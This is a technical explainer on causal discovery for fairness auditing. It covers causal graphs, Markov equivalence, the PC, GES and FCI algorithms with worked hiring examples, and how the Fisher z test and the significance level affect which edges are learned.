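# Causal Discovery for Fairness: Learning Causal Graphs over Variables and over Clusters, and the Role of the Significance Level

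## Why fairness methods need a causal graph and how much of it data can show

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions disadvantage people because of a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Many fairness criteria are purely statistical, such as comparing the shares of men and women whom a model recommends for a job. Causal criteria concern what the model would predict if a person's gender or race were different. Answering that question requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others, and nobody has a reliable one for most decisions. Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the graph from data. It can recover some of the arrows, but no amount of data will reveal certain others.

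### One gap, several explanations

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses the example of hiring for a physically demanding job, where the employer has each applicant's gender, nationality, education, physical test scores and medical results. Suppose the firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. A recruiter may be marking women down for being women, which in a causal graph is an arrow directly from gender to the decision. Or the firm may hire on the physical test alone. If men score higher on average, gender influences the decision through the score.

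A common cause can also produce a gap. For example, the region where applicants grew up may shape both their nationality and their schooling. A firm that hires on schooling will then show a gap between nationalities even if nationality itself influences nothing. Gender is less likely to be affected by this problem, since hardly anything in a personnel file could cause it.

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, count a direct effect of the sensitive attribute as always unfair, and an effect through an intermediate feature as fair or unfair depending on the feature. An earlier, longer version with the same title (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from hiring, where education can justify a gap but a hobby that reveals the applicant's gender cannot.

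An admissible feature is one through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately influence the decision. People have to decide which features are admissible, and the answer depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, point out that a fitness test may suit construction work but not accounting. According to *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020), methods that ignore this distinction and remove every gender gap might reject a man in favour of a much weaker woman for a job that needs strength.

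*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) retells the best-known real case, graduate admission at UC Berkeley in 1973. Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and within departments the figures slightly favoured women. To decide whether the overall gap was discrimination, one has to know whether gender influences department choice, which a causal graph would represent as an arrow. One also has to make a value judgement about whether department choice is admissible, that is, a legitimate route for gender to affect admission.

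### Causal graphs and interventions

The causal graphs in this literature are mostly directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. Each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a direct cause (a "parent") to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, interpret X → Y to mean that, if every other variable in the graph stays fixed, forcing X to vary makes Y vary with it, but forcing Y to vary does not make X vary.

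Each node has an equation that determines its value. In Chikahara's graph, one of the physical test scores is an unknown function of gender, a medical result, education and random noise. An intervention replaces a node's equation with a constant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A = a), which means that A is set to a for everyone, regardless of its causes. In the graph, this removes the arrows into A and leaves all the others in place.

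So P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y among people who happen to have A = a, and P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution if everyone had it. Binkytė and colleagues compare the two in a pair of graphs that differ in a single arrow. Both graphs contain A → Y and C → Y. If the remaining arrow is A → C, then C is a mediator, nothing points into A, and the two distributions coincide: the raw gap between groups is the total effect of A. If it is C → A, then C is a confounder, and the correct formula averages over C as it occurs in the whole population:

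P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Y | A = a, C = c) P(C = c)

Here C is an adjustment set, meaning that an auditor can use its observed distribution to compute the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. An auditor who has the arrow backwards will apply the wrong formula and can report a very different amount of discrimination from the same data.

It is not obvious what an intervention on gender or race would be. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, note that nobody can perform one in a randomised trial and suggest intervening on proxies such as a name. Experiments that send employers identical résumés under different names do roughly this. Most causal definitions of fairness still use interventions on the attribute itself.

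### Interventional and counterfactual fairness

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the admissible features and Ŷ for the model's prediction. In Chikahara's formulation the prediction is interventionally fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X = x))

for every prediction y, all values a and a′ of the sensitive attribute, and every value x of the admissible features. In the hiring case, imagine fixing everybody's physical test score at the same value and then setting everybody's gender first to male and then to female. The distribution of recommendations must not change. Influence through the test score drops out, because the score no longer responds to gender. Influence by any other route, such as a direct arrow or a detour through medical results, still counts as unfair.

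The name varies between papers. Salimi and colleagues, who introduced the definition, use "interventional fairness" only for a stricter condition, in which the equality holds whichever set of features one fixes. They call a prediction "justifiably fair" if the equality holds for every set that includes all the admissible features. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses the same two names.

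Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead proposed a condition for each individual. Given everything observed about a person, the prediction must have the same distribution as it would if that person had belonged to another group. This condition involves counterfactual distributions, and computing these generally requires the equations behind the graph. Interventional distributions, which describe a whole population, can be computed from the graph and the data alone if no common cause is missing.

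A rule can treat individuals differently because of their gender even when group outcomes are equal. Salimi and colleagues construct a rule that admits members of one gender only if they have a hidden trait and members of the other only if they lack it. If half of all people have the trait, both genders have a 50% chance of admission and the rule is interventionally fair, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different. Counterfactual fairness also misses this case because the trait is unobserved.

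The arrows matter for building a fair model as much as for auditing one. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, the features that one cannot reach from A by following arrows. Changing A does not change these features, so it cannot change a prediction based only on them. To use this result, a designer must know which features are descendants of gender.

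### What independence reveals about the arrows

A table of data shows patterns of dependence between variables, but not the arrows of a causal graph. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning either of the two gives no more information about the other. A DAG restricts where such independences can occur through a rule about paths.

A path is a sequence of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it, like Z in X → Z ← Y. A set S of variables blocks the path if S contains a non-collider on it, or if the path has a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, S "d-separates" them, and the graph implies that X and Y are conditionally independent given S.

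Unlike conditioning on other variables, conditioning on a collider opens a path that was closed, which can mislead a fairness audit. Salimi and colleagues describe a hypothetical college whose two departments admit on qualifications alone, with half of each gender qualified. Which department people apply to depends on both their gender and their qualifications, so department is a collider. Department A admits 80% of its female applicants and 100% of its male ones, and department B admits 20% and 44.4%. Both comparisons wrongly suggest discrimination against women.

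Inferring a graph from independences requires assuming the converse of the blocking rule. This assumption, called faithfulness, is that every independence in the data reflects the graph and not, for example, a direct and an indirect effect that happen to cancel. Many methods also assume causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, acknowledge that causal sufficiency may be difficult to satisfy in some psychological studies, and I see little reason to expect it to be easier to satisfy with personnel data.

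Even with both assumptions, some graphs remain indistinguishable. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same uncoupled colliders, meaning colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. Such DAGs are Markov equivalent and form a Markov equivalence class. A class is usually drawn as a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which has an arrow wherever all the DAGs in the class agree on an edge's direction and a plain line wherever they differ.

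Without faithfulness, even less of the graph can be learned from data. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) describes distributions for which a discovery algorithm cannot identify even a single Markov equivalence class. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates along a path that no legitimate feature justifies. Their proof uses two graphs that are not Markov equivalent, so they can share a distribution only if faithfulness fails. They argue that such failures arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

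### Three graphs for one dataset

Suppose gender (A), a medical result (M) and the hiring decision (Y) are pairwise dependent, but A and Y are independent given M. Three DAGs fit this pattern: the chain A → M → Y, the fork A ← M → Y, and the reversed chain A ← M ← Y. In all of them, M is a non-collider on the only path between A and Y. The data rule out the collider A → M ← Y, which would make gender and the decision independent until one conditions on M. The CPDAG is therefore A — M — Y, with both edges undirected.

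An invented example shows how complete the ambiguity is. Men and women apply in equal numbers, 80% of the men and 40% of the women get a clear medical result, and the firm hires 60% of those with a clear result and 10% of the rest. The hiring rates are then 50% for men and 30% for women, as before.

The fork generates the same table if 60% of applicants have a clear result and men make up two thirds of that group and a quarter of the others. The reversed chain also generates it if the firm hires 40% of applicants, and 90% of those hired and 40% of those rejected have a clear result. The general reason, as Verma and Pearl explain, is that P(A)P(M | A) and P(M)P(A | M) are, by Bayes' rule, two ways of writing the same joint distribution.

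| Graph | Does gender influence the medical result? | Hiring rate if all were men | Hiring rate if all were women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A → M → Y | Yes | 50% | 30% |
| A ← M → Y | No | 40% | 40% |
| A ← M ← Y | No | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the medical result is not admissible. Under the chain, gender changes the hiring rate by 20 percentage points through an illegitimate route, so the process is unfair. Under the fork, the same gap arises because the medical result is a common cause of gender and hiring, and gender itself has no effect on hiring. Under the reversed chain, neither gender nor the medical result affects hiring, so even changing the medical results would not change who is hired.

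If M were the physical test score and were admissible, the ambiguity would be harmless. Gender has no effect on the decision in any of the three graphs once an intervention fixes M, so all three count as fair.

Background knowledge settles this example, since medical results do not cause anyone's gender, but the data do not show this. As Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues put it, one cannot tell a mediator from a confounder from the independences alone, "no matter how much data is available". For a pair such as education and health, the causal order is much less obvious.

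Further variables can help determine the direction of edges. In Chikahara's hiring graph, gender and education both point into a test score and have no edge between them, so this collider fixes the direction of both arrows. The expected ambiguity depends on the kind of graph. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) note that Markov equivalence classes are small on average if every DAG is equally likely and causal sufficiency holds, but they prove that the expected size is exponentially large for sparse random DAGs.

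### Equivalence and estimation error

Even with infinite data, independences cannot distinguish between DAGs in the same equivalence class. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) points out that algorithms that rely on independences can identify at most the equivalence class, even with a conditional independence oracle, an imaginary device that answers every independence question correctly. Narrowing the class further takes background knowledge, an experiment or stronger assumptions about the equations. The CPDAG does at least show the ambiguity, with a plain line wherever the direction is open, and an analyst can work out the verdict for each DAG in the class.

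Estimation error comes from finite samples. The PC algorithm removes edges based on independence tests, and the GES algorithm searches for the equivalence class with the best score. Both must infer from limited data whether a dependence is real. In PC, this inference depends on the significance level α. If a test's p-value is below α, the test rejects independence and PC keeps the edge, though a later test may remove it. At α = 0.05, a well-calibrated test rejects one true independence in twenty.

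A larger sample makes real dependences easier to detect, but weak ones can take a lot of data, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) stresses. Glymour and colleagues note that PC finds the true equivalence class in the large-sample limit if its independence decisions become correct. They also note that faithfulness alone gives neither error probabilities for a finite sample nor confidence intervals for the graph.

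Suppose the true graph is A → M → Y and the sample is small. The test can err in two ways, neither of which is visible in the resulting graph. It may miss the dependence between gender and the decision. PC then removes the edge between them without having conditioned on M, concludes that M is a collider, and returns A → M ← Y. Both edges are now directed, but the one between M and Y points the wrong way. No directed path leads from gender to the decision, so an auditor would clear the employer. If the test instead wrongly rejects the independence of A and Y given M, PC keeps an edge between gender and the decision, and the auditor may report direct discrimination that does not exist.

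## How the PC and GES algorithms learn a graph over variables

PC and GES both turn a table of data into a CPDAG, the graph that represents a Markov equivalence class. PC starts with every possible edge and uses independence tests to remove the unnecessary ones. GES starts with no edges and adds or removes them to improve a score. With unlimited data and the right assumptions, they return the same graph.

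### How PC deletes and directs edges

PC is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on the fact that, in a faithful distribution, two variables share an edge exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent. Testing every pair given every subset of the other variables would therefore find the edges, but even ten variables would require 11,520 tests.

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, explain why PC can test fewer conditioning sets. If any set separates two variables in a DAG, then the parents of one of the two also separate them. Parents are neighbours, so PC only needs to condition on sets of one variable's neighbours. The true neighbours are unknown at the start, but as long as the tests are correct, PC never removes a true edge from its working graph, so a variable's current neighbours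 always include its parents.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a complete undirected graph, with a line between every pair of variables.
2. Test each pair for independence without conditioning on anything. If the pair is independent, delete the line and store the empty set as the pair's separating set.
3. Test each remaining pair given one other variable, chosen from the current neighbours of either member of the pair. If the pair is independent, delete the line and store the conditioning variable. Repeat with sets of two, then three, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbours left to form a set of the required size.
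4. Find every triple X — Z — Y in which X and Y share no line. If Z is missing from the separating set of X and Y, make Z a collider: X → Z ← Y.
5. Direct further edges with Meek's rules until none of them applies.

Step 4 follows from the blocking rule for paths. Every separating set has to contain Z if Z is a non-collider, and none can contain it if Z is a collider. The algorithm can therefore tell whether Z is a collider by checking the stored set, without running another test.

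Meek's rules, named after Christopher Meek, direct an edge when the opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 4 has already excluded:

- Given X → Z — Y with no edge between X and Y, direct Z → Y. The other direction would make Z a collider.
- Given X → Z → Y and X — Y, direct X → Y. The other direction would close a loop.
- Given X — Y, X — Z → Y and X — W → Y, with no edge between Z and W, direct X → Y. If Y pointed to X, then Z and W would also have to point to X to avoid loops, and X would become a new collider.

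If the distribution is faithful to a DAG without hidden common causes and every conditional independence test gives the correct result, PC returns the CPDAG of that DAG. With real data, PC tests conditional independence at significance level α, often with the Fisher z test.

### PC on four hiring variables

Suppose gender (A) and education (E) both influence a physical test score (T), and the score alone determines an applicant's chances of being hired (H). The true graph is A → T ← E with T → H. The complete graph over these four variables has six lines. Assume every independence test gives the correct answer.

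| Size of conditioning set | Independences found | Lines deleted | Lines left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A and E | A — E | A — T, A — H, E — T, E — H, T — H |
| 1 | A and H given T; E and H given T | A — H, E — H | A — T, E — T, T — H |
| 2 | none | none | A — T, E — T, T — H |

In the first round, only gender (A) and education (E) are independent, because every path between them is blocked at the collider, the score (T). Gender and hiring (H) are dependent, since gender affects the score and the score affects hiring. In the second round, conditioning on the score blocks that path, so the algorithm removes the edge between gender and hiring. It removes the edge between education and hiring for the same reason.

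In the third round, only T still has enough neighbours to form a conditioning set of two. PC tests T against each neighbour given the other two, finds dependence every time, and stops. If it takes the variables in the order A, E, T, H, it runs 17 different tests out of a possible 24.

Three triples remain to be checked, all with T in the middle. The separating set of A and E is empty, so it does not contain T, and PC directs A → T ← E. The separating set of A and H is {T}, so T is not a collider between them, and the same holds for E and H. Meek's first rule then applies to A → T — H. If H pointed to T, T would be a collider between A and H, which the separating set rules out. PC therefore directs T → H, and every edge now has a direction.

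In this graph, no arrow points into gender, so the raw hiring gap between men and women is the total effect of gender. All of that effect runs through the test score, so the process is fair exactly when the score is admissible.

But the arrows depend heavily on the first test. Suppose gender also influences education, which adds the arrow A → E to the true graph. PC then keeps the line between A and E, so A — T — E is no longer a triple with unconnected ends, and PC finds no collider. It returns four undirected edges, which represent eight DAGs, and gender influences hiring in three of them.

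The background assumption that nothing causes gender rules out six of the eight DAGs. The remaining two both contain T → H and differ only in whether education influences the test score or the reverse. But we can no longer conclude from the data alone that the score affects hiring.

### The order of the variables

The order in which PC tests pairs of variables can affect the result when a test gives a wrong answer, because each deleted edge shrinks the set of neighbours from which later tests draw their conditioning variables. If every answer is correct, the order makes no difference.

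Colombo and Maathuis construct an example with five variables, X1 to X5, in which one test wrongly finds X3 and X4 independent although they share an edge. X2 and X4 are in fact independent given X1 and X3. If PC tests X2 and X4 first, it correctly deletes the edge between them, and its only mistake is to delete the edge between X3 and X4. If it tests X3 and X4 first, it deletes that edge, X3 is no longer a neighbour of X4, and PC never runs the test that would have removed the edge between X2 and X4. The same test error therefore produces one wrong edge or two, depending on the order of the columns.

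The PC-stable variant updates the list of neighbours only at the end of each round, so the undirected graph no longer depends on the order of the variables. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) notes that this requires additional tests.

The directions can still vary because two variables may have several separating sets, and PC stores whichever it finds first. Colombo and Maathuis propose a majority rule as one remedy. The rule looks for all the separating sets among the two variables' neighbours and makes the middle variable of a triple a collider only if fewer than half of the sets contain it. An exact tie leaves the triple undecided.

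The column order matters more when there are many variables. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, with 25 random orderings of the genes. Each graph had roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared under every ordering and about 2,000 under at most half of them. They consider the problem minor when there are few variables, as in most fairness datasets, but PC-stable is still the safer default because the column order cannot affect the result of its first stage.

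Wrong test results can also contradict each other. Two triples may imply opposite directions for the same edge, in which case the implementation that Colombo and Maathuis describe keeps the direction it assigned last. According to *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008), PC can even return a graph that is not a valid CPDAG, because every way of directing its remaining undirected edges creates a cycle or a new collider. Such a graph represents no equivalence class, so a fairness method that goes through the DAGs in the class cannot use it until someone repairs it.

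### How GES scores equivalence classes

GES (greedy equivalence search) looks for the graph with the best score, where the score measures how well a graph fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. It searches step by step because checking every graph is infeasible beyond a handful of variables. There are 543 DAGs over four variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ over ten.

The usual score for continuous data is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, for a model in which each variable is a linear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Up to a constant that is the same for every graph, it is

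BIC(G) = Σ_j [ −(n/2) log σ̂_j² − (k_j/2) log n ]

Here n is the number of observations, k_j is the number of parents of variable j in the graph G, and σ̂_j² is the residual variance from a linear regression of variable j on those parents. The first term is larger when the graph fits the data better, and the second subtracts ½ log n for each edge. Higher scores are better.

This score is decomposable: it is a sum with one term per variable. Adding an arrow into the test score changes only that variable's term, so GES can evaluate the arrow with one regression instead of refitting the entire graph. All DAGs in a Markov equivalence class have the same score, so GES can search over classes and score each class using any of its members.

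The search starts from the class of the empty graph and has two phases. In the forward phase, GES considers every class it can reach by adding a single edge to a DAG in the current class without creating a cycle. It moves to the class with the highest score and repeats until no addition improves the score. The backward phase does the same with deletions. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) mentions an optional third phase, which reverses edges to improve the result on finite samples.

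The hiring graph shows how a score can determine the direction of an edge. In a hypothetical version, all four variables are numerical. A and E each have variance 1, T is the sum of A, E and noise with variance 1, and H is T plus noise with variance 1. With 1,000 observations, the penalty for each edge is about 3.5 points. The gains below are approximate and exclude this penalty.

- The first edge is T — H. Knowing T reduces the unexplained variance of H from 4 to 1, which is worth 500 × log 4, or 693 points.
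- The edges A — T and E — T are tied for second place. Either reduces the unexplained variance of T from 3 to 2, for 203 points. Say that chance favours A. The class is now A — T — H.
- Next, GES has to attach E. Drawing T → E reduces the unexplained variance of E from 1 to 2/3 and gains 203 points. Drawing E → T alongside A → T reduces that of T from 2 to 1 and gains 347 points. The collider wins.

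This is the true graph, A → T ← E with T → H. Adding an edge between gender and education, or between gender and hiring, would normally improve the fit by less than the 3.5-point penalty for an extra edge, so the forward phase ends. Deleting any edge would lower the score by hundreds of points, so the backward phase changes nothing. PC and GES find the collider from the same evidence, which is that A and E are independent but both help to predict T.

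The backward phase removes edges that seemed useful early on but later became redundant. For example, gender predicts hiring only while the test score is not in the model, so a search that first added the edge between A and H would need to delete it later.

### What guarantees GES has

GES has a large-sample guarantee like PC's. This guarantee depends on the score being locally consistent. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (Nazaret and Blei, 2025) defines a score as locally consistent if adding an arrow from X to Y raises the score when X and Y are dependent given the current parents of Y, and lowers it when they are independent given those parents. The Gaussian BIC has this property once the sample is large enough.

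The forward phase therefore keeps adding edges as long as the graph implies an independence that is absent from the data, because some additional edge would raise the score. It can add unnecessary edges, which the backward phase removes. If the distribution is also faithful to a DAG, GES recovers the true equivalence class.

*Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) proves that, in the large-sample limit, the guarantee holds from any starting class if each move is valid and raises the score, even if it is not the best move available. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (2015) points out that GES could in theory skip the forward phase and start from the complete graph. In practice, the complete graph is a bad place to start because a dense class can have exponentially many neighbouring classes (*Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, 2013).

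With finite data, the path the search takes strongly affects the result. Nazaret and Blei simulated datasets of 10,000 observations and found that GES often returned the wrong class, especially when the true graph was dense. It tended to include too many edges. Its graphs also scored consistently lower than the true graph, so the errors came mainly from the search stopping at a local optimum rather than from the BIC. Their own version, XGES, deletes edges as soon as doing so raises the score instead of waiting for a second phase, and it recovered the true graphs more accurately.

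Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, also found more false edges with GES than with PC. GES recovered a large share of the true edges, while PC returned fewer edges, of which 91% were correct. Neither result is obviously better for an audit, since either a false edge or a missing one can reverse the audit's conclusion.

GES has no significance level, but the BIC penalty plays the same role by determining how much an edge must improve the fit to be included. An analyst who uses GES therefore still accepts a threshold, the one built into the BIC. Nazaret and Blei write the penalty with an adjustable multiplier, which is 1 in the original BIC.

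### The assumptions, applied to hiring data

Both algorithms assume acyclicity, causal sufficiency and faithfulness. GES also needs a scoring model that suits the data, and PC needs a suitable test. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) describes such assumptions as usually untestable and sometimes hard to meet in real datasets.

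**Acyclicity** rules out feedback, such as education raising income and income paying for more education. If a dataset records when each happened, a DAG can represent this process with separate variables for each year. A personnel file that lists only the current values doesn't separate the years, so no DAG over those columns describes the process properly.

**Causal sufficiency** is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions for social data. Family wealth, neighbourhood, health and personal contacts influence many of the features in a typical dataset but are rarely recorded in it. In the hiring example, leaving out one variable is enough to reverse the conclusion.

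Suppose some applicants trained with a friend who works at the firm. The training improved their test scores, and the friend also recommended them. Nobody recorded this. Gender still influences hiring only through the test score T, but T is now a collider between gender and the friendship, so conditioning on T opens the path from gender through the friendship to hiring. No set of measured variables makes A and H independent, so PC keeps the line between them. It keeps the line between E and H for the same reason.

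PC then finds two colliders, A → T ← E and A → H ← E, and leaves T — H undirected. The output has a direct arrow from gender to the hiring decision. If the test score is admissible, the true process is fair, but an auditor who trusts this graph will report direct discrimination. The results of the independence tests were all correct, so a larger sample would not help. GES would go wrong too, because its guarantee also assumes that no common cause is missing.

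*Causal Discovery* (Magliacane, 2026) counts the absence of selection bias as part of causal sufficiency. Selection bias is a further problem for hiring data, since firms have records only of people who applied. If both gender and education influence who applies, they will be dependent among applicants even if they are independent in the population. PC then keeps the line between A and E in the first round and returns the undirected graph with eight possible DAGs.

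**Faithfulness** fails when effects cancel. For example, a firm that notices that its fitness test disadvantages women may give women extra points until the hiring rates match. Gender then affects hiring by two routes that cancel, so PC finds A and H independent in the first round and removes the edge between them, although the firm uses gender directly. The standard defence of faithfulness, which Kalisch and Bühlmann also mention, is that exact cancellation has probability zero if effect strengths are drawn at random. It does not apply here because employers do not set them at random.

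Near-cancellation is also a problem, because a policy that almost closes a gap leaves a dependence detectable only in a very large dataset. To prove that PC finds the right undirected graph in large samples, Kalisch and Bühlmann have to assume that nonzero partial correlations do not shrink towards zero too quickly as the sample grows.

The Gaussian BIC assumes linear effects and Gaussian noise, but gender and yes-or-no hiring decisions are not Gaussian. There are versions of the BIC for categorical variables, but many personnel files mix categorical and continuous variables. Nonlinear effects are also a problem. If both the least and the most educated applicants do badly on the physical test, education can be uncorrelated with the test result while still influencing it, and GES with a linear score may leave out the edge. PC has the same problem when it uses partial correlations, but the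 user can switch to a different independence test without changing the rest of the algorithm.

None of these methods allows for measurement error, according to the comparison by Montagna and colleagues. Suppose the firm hires on actual strength, as judged during a trial shift, and the recorded test score is only a noisy measure of it. Conditioning on the score then only partly blocks the path from gender through strength to hiring. Some dependence between gender and hiring remains, so in a large enough sample PC will keep the edge between them.

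### FCI, for data with hidden common causes

The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) does not assume causal sufficiency. It starts from PC's undirected graph, runs additional tests, and returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of an edge has its own mark. As Binkytė and colleagues explain, a double-headed arrow X ↔ Y indicates a hidden common cause, and a circle indicates that the data do not determine the mark at that end. An edge with a circle at X and an arrowhead at Y means that X causes Y, or that they share a hidden cause, or both. An arrow X → Y means that X causes Y, possibly only through other variables. In the example with the friend at the firm, FCI returns a circle at gender and an arrowhead at hiring, and circles at both ends of the edge between the test score and hiring. Since nothing causes gender, an auditor could rule out a hidden common cause and infer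 that gender affects hiring. The graph would be correct, but it would not show whether the effect is direct, so it would not settle whether the hiring is fair.

### What PC costs with 15 and with 45 variables

Chikahara gives the worst-case complexity of PC as O(d_v² 2^p), where d_v is the number of variables and p is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. The first factor reflects the number of pairs of variables, and the second is the number of subsets of a set of p neighbours. The formula gives only an order of magnitude.

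| Largest number of neighbours | 15 variables | 45 variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,800 | 16,200 |
| 6 | 14,400 | 129,600 |
| Every other variable | 3.7 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Going from 15 to 45 variables multiplies the bound by nine if the number of neighbours stays the same, and each additional neighbour doubles it. It is therefore feasible to learn a sparse graph over 45 variables, but not a dense one. This is a particular problem for fairness datasets, because the sensitive attribute may well influence a large share of the other features. Even if gender is the only variable with as many as 20 neighbours, the bound for 45 variables is already about two billion.

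The formula may be optimistic. Kalisch and Bühlmann give an older bound, d_v^p in the same notation, which with six neighbours grows by a factor of 729 between 15 and 45 variables. The larger figure is worth taking seriously partly because PC starts with a complete graph, so in the early rounds it draws conditioning sets from far more variables than the true neighbours. How quickly that pool shrinks depends on the data. Kalisch and Bühlmann add that their bound can be very loose, and that outside the worst case PC can handle graphs where some variables have as many as 30 neighbours.

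In Chikahara's simulations with 45 variables, the time needed to run PC and then cluster the variables varied widely between datasets, so running times at this size are hard to predict. More tests also mean more chances for error, and wrongly deleting an edge early on affects every later test that would have used the missing neighbour. Both problems are reasons to learn a smaller graph over groups of variables, as the CLOC algorithm does in *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Markovian Systems* by Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues.

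## The Fisher z test and what the significance level does to the graph

For continuous data, PC usually tests conditional independence with the Fisher z test, which compares a partial correlation to the values that chance alone would produce in a sample of the same size.

The partial correlation r of X and Y given a set of variables S is the correlation between the residuals from regressing X on S and the residuals from regressing Y on S. In the numerical version of the hiring graph (A → T ← E with T → H), gender and hiring have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to 0 given the test score. Gender and education have a correlation of 0, which becomes −0.5 given the test score, because the score is a collider.

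The test then transforms r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The transformation makes the sampling error almost independent of the true correlation. For Gaussian data, z is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − |S| − 3), as *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) sets out. Here n is the number of observations and |S| is the number of conditioning variables. PC rejects independence at significance level α if

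√(n − |S| − 3) · |z| > Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2)

The right-hand side is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, equal to 2.58 for α = 0.01, 1.96 for α = 0.05 and 1.64 for α = 0.10.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 applicants gives a partial correlation of 0.07 between gender and hiring given the test score. The Fisher z statistic is then 2.21, and the p-value is about 0.027. PC deletes the edge between gender and hiring at α = 0.01 but keeps it at α = 0.05, so an auditor using the same data may report direct discrimination at the higher level.

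For jointly Gaussian data the test is hard to improve on. A partial correlation of zero is then equivalent to conditional independence, as *The Dual PC Algorithm and the Role of Gaussianity for Structure Learning* (2021) notes. *Uniformly most powerful unbiased test for conditional independence in Gaussian graphical model* (2016) proves that the exact test of a partial correlation, which Fisher z approximates, has the highest power of any unbiased test. (A test is unbiased if it is at least as likely to reject independence when a dependence exists as when none does.)

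### The smallest correlation that counts as dependence

Solving the rejection rule for r gives the smallest sample partial correlation that PC treats as a dependence:

r_min = tanh(Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2) / √(n − |S| − 3))

The table below shows this cut-off when the test conditions on two variables. The sample sizes are those of German credit (a benchmark dataset of people classed as good or bad credit risks), Chikahara's simulated datasets, and Adult (a benchmark for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 a year).

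| α | n = 1,000 (German credit) | n = 5,000 (simulations) | n = 48,842 (Adult) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

The sample size affects the cut-off much more than α does. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the cut-off by about a third, whereas moving from German credit to the larger Adult dataset divides it by seven.

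In a firm that hires 40% of its applicants, and where half the applicants are women, a correlation of 0.081 corresponds to a gap of about 8 percentage points between the hiring rates of men and women, and a correlation of 0.012 to a gap of about one point. The same α = 0.01 therefore sets very different thresholds in the two datasets.

In a small dataset, PC often misses real effects. It detects a true partial correlation right at the cut-off only about half the time. With 1,000 rows and α = 0.01, the true partial correlation has to be about 0.11 for PC to detect it in 80% of samples.

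In a large dataset, PC will keep edges for dependences that are too weak to matter or that come from a violated assumption. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) gives a formula for the partial correlation that a hidden common cause produces between two variables in a linear Gaussian model. If the hidden cause explains the same share of the variance left in each variable after accounting for the measured causes, the partial correlation equals that share. At α = 0.01, a hidden cause that explains 1.2% of this remaining variance is enough to produce a false edge in about half of samples the size of Adult. With 1,000 rows, it would have to explain about 8%.

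### Why α is not the error rate of the graph

PC permanently removes an edge if any test of it has a p-value of α or more, as in the pseudocode that Binkytė and colleagues give. An edge therefore survives only if every test of it rejects independence.

This makes it easy for PC to remove true edges. If PC tests a true edge ten times, and each test independently has a 95% chance of detecting the dependence, the edge survives about 60% of the time. In practice the results are correlated, so the survival rate is usually higher, but it can't exceed the power of the weakest test.

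The chance of a false edge depends on how many conditioning sets separate the two variables. In the hiring graph, only the empty set separates gender and education. If that test wrongly rejects independence, no later test will remove the edge, because gender and education are dependent given the test score, hiring, or both. The chance of a false edge between them is therefore about α.

If a variable is unrelated to everything else, every conditioning set separates it from the others, so PC has many opportunities to remove a false edge. But these tests use the same data and give similar results, so the chance of a false edge may be only a little below α. The chance can also be far above α if PC has wrongly deleted other edges, because it may then never condition on the variable that would have separated two variables.

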